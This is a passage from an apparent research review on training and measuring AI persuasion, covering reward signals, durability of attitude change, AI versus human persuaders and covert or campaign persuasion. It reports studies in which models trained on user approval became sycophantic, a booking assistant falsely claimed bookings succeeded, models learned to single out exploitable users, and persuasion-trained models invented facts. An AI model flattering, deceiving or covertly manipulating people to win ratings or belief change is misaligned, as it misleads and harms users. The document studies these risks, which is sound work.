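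These correlations rest on very few data points, and their 95% intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.55 and from −0.6 to 0.8. Attitudes and actions were "uncorrelated" in this sample, but the data don't rule out a fairly strong relationship between them.

The result for information is more convincing, partly because the researchers planned that analysis before the second experiment. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support, but it was the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. The other seven strategies averaged about 20 points. With groups of this size, the gap is a little more than twice its standard error. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

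In the first experiment, facts about the petition raised support nearly three times as much as the varied prompts did, but produced about as many extra signatures (12 and 13 percentage points, respectively). So information probably doesn't discourage action, but its clear advantage in changing attitudes doesn't seem to extend to getting people to act.

One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Supporters who haven't got round to signing need a prompt to do it now, and more facts about pig farming may not help. A reward model trained on attitude ratings, like the one in the *Levers* experiments, would mainly learn what changes non-supporters' attitudes.

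A developer who wants signatures could avoid this problem by training on signatures, which arrive as soon as the conversation ends, but they are a noisier signal. If half of the participants sign, the outcome has an SD of 50 pp, compared with about 15.5 for the *Levers* ratings, so detecting a 2 pp improvement would take about 9,800 people per version instead of about 940. There may also be less to learn, since the best and worst strategies differed by only 7.5 pp. For anyone who wants people to vote or change how they live, signatures are still only a proxy, because signing a petition is easy.

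### Training on hearts and return visits

Meta has trained chatbots on approval from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the training signal was the heart emoji that people can add to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

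The version trained most strongly against this reward model got 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When Han and colleagues trained the model too strongly, it began to close its replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It had apparently learned to imitate the end of a friendly conversation, where users often add a heart.

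Meta developed 15 versions of its character chatbots, which play personas designed by users, with the aim of increasing engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much active users used them.

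The twelfth version was the exception. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from the public, an unusually high rate, yet use among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. They took their main reward from paid annotators because signals from users' behavior remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to choose examples for the model to imitate.

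So a company with millions of users can raise engagement and approval in repeated cycles, much as advertisers do with clicks. But neither Meta team measured whether users came to believe anything new.

### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

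OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

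The same kind of feedback then helped the update pass its tests. Users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. A company that trains a model on approval can't expect to catch the resulting errors by using approval to judge the model.

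This episode is good evidence that approval from real users can favour flattery, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of past conversations. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

Some users may have come to hold false beliefs more firmly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, three of whom died. Without a comparison group, these cases can't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused, or whether training on engagement was responsible.

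### When approval depends on a false belief

Five months before OpenAI's update, a simulation had produced more extreme behavior from the same kind of reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. They used four settings:

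- **Therapy:** the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
- **Politics:** it learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.
- **Advice:** when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the bad consequences.
- **Booking:** when its booking tool failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

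In the therapy and politics settings, the model got approval by endorsing what people already wanted or believed. In the booking setting, it got approval by planting a false belief, because a traveller who thinks they have a ticket gives a better rating than one who knows they don't. Training on approval can therefore change beliefs without anyone intending it, but only towards beliefs that earn better ratings. A campaign couldn't use this reward to make people support a congestion charge unless supporting it made them rate the chatbot higher.

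The model could also learn whom to manipulate. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else suitable advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this, and the trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

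Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets but learned to steer people away from booking instead.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behavior. In the advice setting, which they describe as unrealistic, users who took the harmful step then had a good experience. Their experiments show what a model can learn if some people give high ratings to bad behavior. We don't know how many people do this, or whether their ratings are consistent enough for a model to learn from.

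### Training to win sales, votes and likes

Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people, who each chose between two messages. The models learned to imitate the winning messages and, in one version, also to predict what the audience thought of each message.

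The table gives the results for that version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points. The other columns show how often GPT-4o found each problem before and after training.

| Task | Gain, Qwen | Gain, Llama | Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.5 pp | 5.9 pp | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | 3.0 pp | 4.9 pp | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
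| Elections | 3.0 pp | 4.9 pp | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | 7.5 pp | 2.4 pp | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | 7.5 pp | 2.4 pp | Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The problems became more common in nine of ten cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The paper's abstract gives these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. For example, the 188.6% increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen's social media posts. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%.

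The abstract also combines results from different models. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the Llama model with the 6.3-point gain had only 5.7% more misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise comes from the version in the table. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, and the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

Each test covered 1,024 products, candidates or news stories. If the models wrote one message for each, Qwen's disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49, which is too large an increase to be chance, while Llama's misrepresentation rose from about 23 pitches to 27, which could easily be chance. The evidence that this training increases deception is therefore strong for Qwen on disinformation and suggestive for most other combinations of task and model.

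The audience saw only the messages, so training did not penalize the model for inventing details. When a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, a trained model wrote that there were 80. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned the material.

El and Zou also checked one result with people. Participants compared product descriptions from the trained and original Llama models, and in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%) they said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. The simulated audience had preferred the trained model's pitches 55.9% of the time. This is rare evidence that a gain from training on simulated listeners carries over to people, though the study didn't measure what participants actually bought or believed.

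Two studies from 2026 found similar deception in other settings. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained models to bargain, and they became more deceptive even though their only reward was their own payoff. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors and convince a simulated juror in cases from the Old Bailey. With a juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, training the smaller of their two main models increased the average shift in belief from 49 to 86 points. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

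In the Old Bailey experiment, the reward was based on the juror's belief, so replacing engagement with a measure of belief doesn't remove the incentive to deceive. Logical arguments also went with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrications. The best compromise between persuasion and honesty came from combining instructions about acceptable strategies, some honest examples and a penalty for dishonest ones. Training the model to recognise fabricated claims did not reliably help. The same language model played the juror and counted the fabrications, so it may have missed some of the same fabrications in both roles.

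### Could flattery make later persuasion easier?

Approval looks like a poor reward for training an AI to instill a chosen belief. A flattering chatbot would tell both supporters and opponents of a congestion charge that they are right, so both groups might become more confident in their views without average support changing.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage with AI at all may be the main obstacle to using it to make them act, since all their strategies worked about equally well on people who were paid to talk. Training on engagement addresses that obstacle directly. A company could build a chatbot that people like, trust and use every day, and only later have it promote a product or a candidate. For this to work, approval has to favour flattery, flattery has to increase trust and use, and trust has to make people easier to persuade.

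There is good evidence that approval favours flattery. Besides OpenAI's experience, there is a 2023 Anthropic study, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, in which models of human preferences often rated convincing sycophantic answers above more accurate ones. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs. In separate data from users who had left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

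Experiments also support the claim that flattery increases trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* (2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Even one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict.

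Dependence takes longer to develop than willingness to return. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that companion apps can keep people talking after they mean to leave, but it leaves the effect of repeated exposure on trust to future research.

The evidence is weakest for the link from trust to persuasion. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city's flood barrier and had GPT-5.4 argue against the experts' recommended budget. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some also praised the participant's questions and added emojis. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded and more likely to follow it. But praise and emojis on their own made the assistant less persuasive, and the researchers found no indirect effect of this style on persuasion through trust.

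Participants also rated their trust after the conversation, so some may have trusted the assistant because it had persuaded them. A "Great question" from an unfamiliar chatbot is also much weaker than months of agreement from one that someone uses every day. The experiment counts against the idea that any flattery helps persuasion, but it provides little evidence about flattery over a long relationship.

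None of these studies followed the same people to see whether flattery increased their trust in an assistant and whether that trust made them easier to persuade on an unrelated subject. Researchers could randomly assign people a flattering or a neutral assistant for a month, then have both assistants make the same case for a policy that neither had mentioned before. By the earlier calculation, about 940 people in each group would be enough to detect a 2 percentage point advantage for the flattering assistant.

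## How long does persuasion last, and what does the delay do to training?

A rating taken right after a conversation can't show whether a change of opinion will last until an election, so researchers survey the same people again weeks or months later. In two large political experiments, more than half of the effect had disappeared within a month.

### What remained at follow-up

In the first *Levers* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), over 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on that research, reports that roughly one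 third of the effect remained after a month.

The expert study has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their persuadees to another survey. Of the 4,055 people in the policy experiments, 2,782 (69%) rated the same policies again.

Other researchers have followed up on beliefs less connected to current politics. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo argue with each participant against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested conversations meant to make people more aware of the limits of their knowledge. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to shift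 people's moral judgments.

| Study | Outcome | Delay | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers* | Support for policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | Support for policies | 10 months (median) | 14% (12.9 pp fell to 1.9 pp) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | Support for policies | 10 months (median) | 5% (7.3 pp fell to 0.4 pp) |
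| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | All |

Several of these shares are very uncertain. The 95% interval for AI's remaining effect in the expert study runs from 0.4 to 3.3 pp, so the share left could be from about 3% to 26%. The interval for human persuaders includes zero. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't preregister the follow-up, and nearly a third of the participants didn't answer it. However, people who had talked with an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked with a person, and AI's lead held after adjustments for dropout.

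The two-week results are also imprecise. The humility effect was the same size at both surveys, but the interval for the change includes a gain or loss of about half. In the moral experiment, which had only about 50 people, the difference between the treatment and control groups grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, and the interval for the later figure runs from almost zero to about 0.25. The treatment group's average shift towards the chatbot's view nearly doubled, from 0.087 to 0.158, but the control group's scores rose too.

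Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up an experiment on donations to Save the Children. About 4.5 months after the conversations, they gave the persuadees a new £1 bonus and asked how much of it they would donate. Neither AI nor the professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on this new decision. AI's lead over the fundraisers had fallen from 14.7 pp on the day of the conversations to 1.4 pp (interval −2.2 to 5.0). But the charity still keeps the first donation, so it may not matter whether persuasion lasts if the persuader wants only a single act, such as donating, buying something or giving up a password.

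### The conspiracy result and its correction

Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo lowered belief in the chosen conspiracy theory by 16.8 points more than a neutral conversation did. Over the next two months, belief changed by only 0.03 points on average (95% interval −2.2 to 2.3), so most of the effect probably lasted. Even if the 14% of participants who dropped out had all returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

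These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises a warning to readers that the journal *Science* published in 2026. The researchers hadn't applied their screening rules as the paper described, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

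Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected data on 29 September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still say in their corrected summary that the effect remained after two months, but only the first experiment had a follow-up. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. That makes the immediate effect more credible, but the article doesn't report whether those experiments included a two-month follow-up.

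### Why these results don't form one decay curve

These results don't fit a single curve showing how fast persuasion fades. If about 39% of an effect remained after one month and it kept shrinking at the same rate, less than 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the expert study found 14%. Perhaps effects fade quickly at first and then level off, as people stop giving polite answers and forget the weaker arguments. That still wouldn't explain the conspiracy result, which would make the curve rise between the first month and the second.

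The studies differ in too many ways to combine into a single curve of how persuasion changes over time. Even the two most similar ones, which asked UK adults the same kind of questions about policies, used different models and instructions. In *Levers*, GPT-4o followed one of eight strategies, while every model in the expert study's policy experiments had instructions to provide information.

How long persuasion lasts probably also depends on the topic. Someone who changes their mind about immigration will keep hearing arguments from both sides, while someone who learns why the flag on the moon seemed to wave may not hear about it again for months. What people hear in the meantime can matter, since a single corrective conversation undid the effect of the conspiracy promotion that Costello and colleagues tested.

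### What waiting costs

Because sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, detecting AI's remaining effect in the expert study instead of its immediate effect takes

$$\left(\frac{12.9}{1.9}\right)^2 \approx 46$$

times as many people. If 31% of them don't return, the researchers have to start with 67 times as many. The ratings also become noisier, because a person's first rating predicts their answer in ten months less well than their answer in ten minutes. If the correlation between the two ratings fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the unexplained variance would rise by a factor of 1.8, and the multiple would reach about 120.

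These multiples apply to testing whether a model persuades at all. A trainer usually wants to know which of two versions persuades more, and the number of people needed to test that depends on how quickly the gap between them shrinks. The gap between AI and human persuaders fell from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points, and detecting the smaller gap takes about 14 times as many people.

Most training gains are smaller than that. In *Levers*, selection by the reward model added 2.32 pp to the Llama models. If 39% of that gain remained after a month, confirming what was left would take about 4,600 returning people per group, which is feasible for a large study. If only 14% remained after ten months, it would take about 36,000 per group, or 72,000 in total, nearly as many as the 76,977 places in all three *Levers* experiments.

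The delay also slows down repeated training. Hackenburg and colleagues went from the end of their first experiment to testing a reward model in less than two months. With a ten-month wait for ratings, each cycle would take about a year. A developer could keep collecting new conversations while waiting, so the delay wouldn't reduce the number of ratings, but every rating would be for a conversation with an old model.

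If a developer waited ten months to choose between two versions of a model, both might be outdated by then. The expert study began in October 2025 with models that included Claude Opus 4.1, and by the donation experiment in spring 2026, the researchers were using Claude Opus 4.6.

Old ratings are more useful for training a reward model, because it learns which replies persuade people, whoever writes them. The *Levers* reward model learned from conversations with GPT-4o and still improved replies from Llama. It would become less useful if newer models argued in ways that the old conversations didn't include.

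### Predicting the later rating

A developer could follow up with some people once and train a reward model to predict each person's later rating from information available on the day of the conversation, such as their first and second ratings, their confidence and the conversation's content.

If every method kept the same share of its immediate effect, the developer could predict later effects from immediate ones and avoid nearly all the extra cost of measuring them directly. If that share were 14%, an immediate effect of 10 pp with a typical error of 2 pp would predict a later effect of 1.4 pp with a typical error of 0.28 pp. The developer would need one large follow-up to estimate the share, and could then use it for many comparisons.

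Such predictions fail when two methods have the same immediate effect but different effects later. Suppose one chatbot raises Maria's support for the congestion charge by 10 points by showing her that journeys got faster in another city. A second chatbot gets the same 10 points by making it awkward for her to disagree. If the prediction uses only her ratings, both chatbots will get the same reward, although the second chatbot's effect may disappear as soon as she closes the window. Asking her to explain the argument in her own words might help distinguish the two effects.

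A measure that predicts one outcome may not predict another. In the second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that strategies that made people feel they had learned more also changed attitudes more (r = 0.85). Perceived learning didn't predict which strategies got people to sign, however (r = −0.16, p = .70). It might still predict lasting attitude change, but a developer would have to check that against real follow-ups.

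The check would need repeating during training, because a model could learn to make people feel well informed without changing their opinions for long. Following up on a random sample of each new version's conversations would reveal this, but only after a delay. The correction described earlier for simulated listeners, which adds the average prediction error back to the estimate, would work here too.

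### When is an immediate rating good enough?

An immediate rating can be an adequate reward even if most of the effect fades, provided that the methods that win at once also win later. If methods A and B have immediate effects I and keep a share s of them, A still wins later when

$$s_A I_A > s_B I_B$$

If one persuader has a large immediate lead, its effect can fade faster and still remain larger. In the expert study, AI's immediate effect was so much larger than the human one that AI would have stayed ahead even if the share of its effect that lasted had been only 60% of the human share. A small lead is much easier to reverse. Suppose training raises a model's immediate effect from 12 to 12.5 percentage points. If the old version keeps 14% of its effect and the new one keeps 13%, the new version will be less persuasive in the long run, and no affordable follow-up study would detect the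 difference.

Some mistakes of this kind wouldn't ruin training. If the share of an effect that lasts is unrelated to the effect's initial size, choosing whatever has the largest immediate effect will still improve the lasting effect on average. The problem would be serious if the strongest immediate effects tended to fade fastest, which might happen if training taught a model to pressure people.

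Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect as human persuaders did, and its later lead of 1.5 percentage points is statistically clear (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). They had reason to expect AI's effects to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections, and earlier research suggests that attitudes formed with less thought are less persistent.

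This is encouraging for training on immediate ratings, but it is a single comparison between two very different kinds of persuader, so it doesn't show whether immediate ratings would correctly rank two similar versions of a model. The *Levers* follow-up doesn't show this either, because it covered conversations from before the reward model existed. The most useful next test would be a one-month follow-up of people who had received selected or unselected replies.

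### Repeating the persuasion

A persuader can also make up for fading by talking to people again. Suppose each conversation adds E percentage points and a share λ of the total remains when the next one begins. After many conversations, the effect just after each one settles at

$$\frac{E}{1-\lambda}$$

If a monthly conversation raised support by 10 pp and 39% of the accumulated gain remained by the next one, support would eventually settle into a cycle, reaching 16.4 pp above its starting point after each conversation and falling to 6.4 pp above it before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, although the person may have heard all the best arguments by then.

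The best evidence on repetition here comes from a different task. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged possible misinformation with and without an AI's help over four weeks. The AI improved their accuracy by 3.6 percentage points more in the last week than at the start, so they don't seem to have become resistant to the AI. But their accuracy on new items without the AI declined over the same period.

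Because the items changed, this doesn't show whether the effects of repeated arguments for the same opinion add up. Hackenburg and colleagues list that as a question for future research. If the effects do add up, the delay matters much less for an assistant that people use every day, because each effect would only have to last until the next conversation, and a developer could measure that within a day.

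## Do results from paid conversations hold outside the experiment?

In paid text conversations, AI now persuades people better than human experts do. In their expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell the people being persuaded whether their partner was an AI or a human. The AI systems moved policy attitudes by about 12.9 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and every group of human persuaders moved them less than the AI systems did.

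| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Laypeople selected by tournament (87) | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The debaters chose the issues. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour, and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect above the AI's. The highest estimate among them was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater. Among persuadees who opposed a policy at first, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

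The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they also slowed people down, and speed mattered a great deal.

### Human speed and human length

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, far longer and faster than the debaters'. In a second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems match the debaters by waiting about 92 seconds before each reply and writing about 51 words. Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day. For example, if messages had averaged 57 words in the first half of the conversations, the researchers would prompt the models to write 45 in the second half. The final average was 55 words.

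Without these limits, AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 pp. With them, the difference was 0.0 pp (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes largely from claim density. The limits cut the AI's claims by about two thirds, and persuadees' ratings fell most for argument strength and how much they had learned. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Persuadees judged accuracy poorly, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (r = 0.05).

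Claim density probably explains only part of the result. The increase in claims after coaching implies that the coached debaters made about 4.6 per conversation. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so the debaters may have chosen or used their claims better. The limits also changed several things at once. Someone who has to wait a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest whatever it contains, and persuadees did enjoy these conversations less. A cleaner test would limit the number of facts the AI could use without restricting its speed or the length of its replies.

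### Donations from a £1 bonus

In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead of attitudes. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

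The AI was therefore over three times as effective as the canvassers, but that multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is more certain (95% interval 11.3p to 18.1p).

Linch objects that gifts of less than a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The firm's actual donors to Save the Children gave about £36.50 on average. The experiment also left out getting a stranger to stop and listen, which may be the hardest part of a canvasser's job.

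In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a larger sum, a possible £97 lottery prize, with a malaria charity. They did so after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5, after discussing it with another person, or without discussing it. Neither kind of conversation changed their decisions. However, ChatGPT and the human partners were there to give advice, not to raise money, and each group had only about 143 people. If donations varied as much as in the Save the Children experiment, this one could reliably detect only differences of about 14% of the prize or more.

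### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. For eight weeks, 3,160 people used a chatbot in one of three randomly assigned conditions:

- a custom chatbot that covertly argued against the person's own view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
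- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation

Covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation's effect, 0.36 SD, was about as large as those in other experiments. On a 0 to 100 scale where ratings have an SD of 25 points, that is 9 points. The covert effect would be less than 1 point, and it may be zero. If the three groups were the same size, the covert effect's margin of error would be between 0.05 and 0.09 SD, depending on how well people's earlier answers predicted their later ones. Even at the upper end of the wider margin, the covert effect would be about a third of the open one.

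The covert chatbot may have done so little because the policy rarely came up, or because its arguments were weak when it did. Let p be the share of users who discussed the policy once, e the immediate effect on those users, and s the share of that effect left at the final survey. Then

$$\text{average effect} = p \times e \times s$$

The effect of the covert conversations would probably have faded somewhat, because many of them would have taken place weeks before the survey. In the *Levers* experiments, about 39% of the effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), 57% of a chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration remained after five weeks. If the covert arguments had worked as well as the open conversation and then faded at these rates, the average effect would be 0.034 SD if between a sixth and a quarter of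 users had discussed the policy once. If every user had discussed it once, the covert arguments would need to be only 17% to 24% as effective as the open conversation to produce the same average.

The overall averages fit both explanations. Rare exposure seems likely to account for much of the gap, since few people regularly ask a chatbot about one particular economic policy. A study could test this by recording when the policy comes up in both the covert and unmodified groups, then comparing only the users who raised it. Those users might hold firmer views than most, but that would be true in both groups.

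Secrecy itself probably didn't weaken the arguments, because neither of two experiments found that hiding an AI's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them, and this did not detectably change its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), with 1,500 participants, reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. If the covert arguments were weaker, it is more likely because an argument slipped into a conversation about something else can include fewer facts.

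Politeness may also have inflated the figure for the open conversation, but participants who didn't notice the covert persuasion had no such reason to change their answers.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. That is a good argument about unwanted persuasion, but it doesn't cover people who ask for political advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who asked Claude how to help stop one mayoral candidate, and Claude recommended voting for the incumbent.

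In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles (Caucus AI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). A chatbot that favoured one side could reach those 15% without raising the subject itself.

### Texting voters before the midterms

During the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, using campaign-approved material. Some only record what voters care about, while others try to change voters' minds.

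Most people don't reply to political messages from an AI. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites CBS for a response rate of 1.7% in one campaign, with 10% to 20% of respondents staying engaged for an hour or more. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million people in a race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, and over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9%, answered. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* gives a higher figure of 5% to 10%, but it comes from a partner at a firm that specialises in AI texting and has an interest in the rate looking high.

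If everyone who replied moved as far as the persuadees in the expert study, a reply rate of 0.9% to 1.7% would give an average effect of only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points across everyone texted. The actual effect may be even smaller, since many people who reply to a political text probably send one message and stop.

Low reply rates don't show that the AI argued badly. In the system WNYC describes, the AI takes over only after the recipient engages, so people who ignored the first text never saw the AI argue. The rates also don't show whether human volunteers would have got more replies to the same text.

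### What elections and influence operations can show

Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

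This is very weak evidence about the effect of any message. The Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Polls would also have already captured much of any persuasion, because a voter who changes their mind in September will tell a pollster so in October. Only people persuaded after the last poll would make the result differ from it. An AI-generated advertisement is also one-way, so its failure would be little evidence about two-way conversations.

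The expected effect is also far too small to see. Suppose that AI texting moves the result by 0.2 points in the races where campaigns use it, and that the gap between polls and results has an SD of 4 points. By the formula for comparing two groups, detecting the effect would take

$$15.7 \times \left(\frac{4}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}300$$

races with AI texting and as many without it. The House of Representatives has 435 seats. Polling errors also tend to go in the same direction across a country in a given year, so even 6,300 races on one day wouldn't be enough. A campaign could learn far more by choosing at random which voters to text and surveying both groups afterwards.

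Covert influence operations are Tadepalli's other main example. OpenAI's first report on them, from 2024, covered five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

This is better evidence than the election results, because an argument that nobody reads can't persuade anyone. But the scale measures spread, not changes of mind, and the report includes only operations that OpenAI caught. Those operations also used models available in 2024. Tadepalli adds a newer case: the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

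### Is the AI unpersuasive, or unheard?

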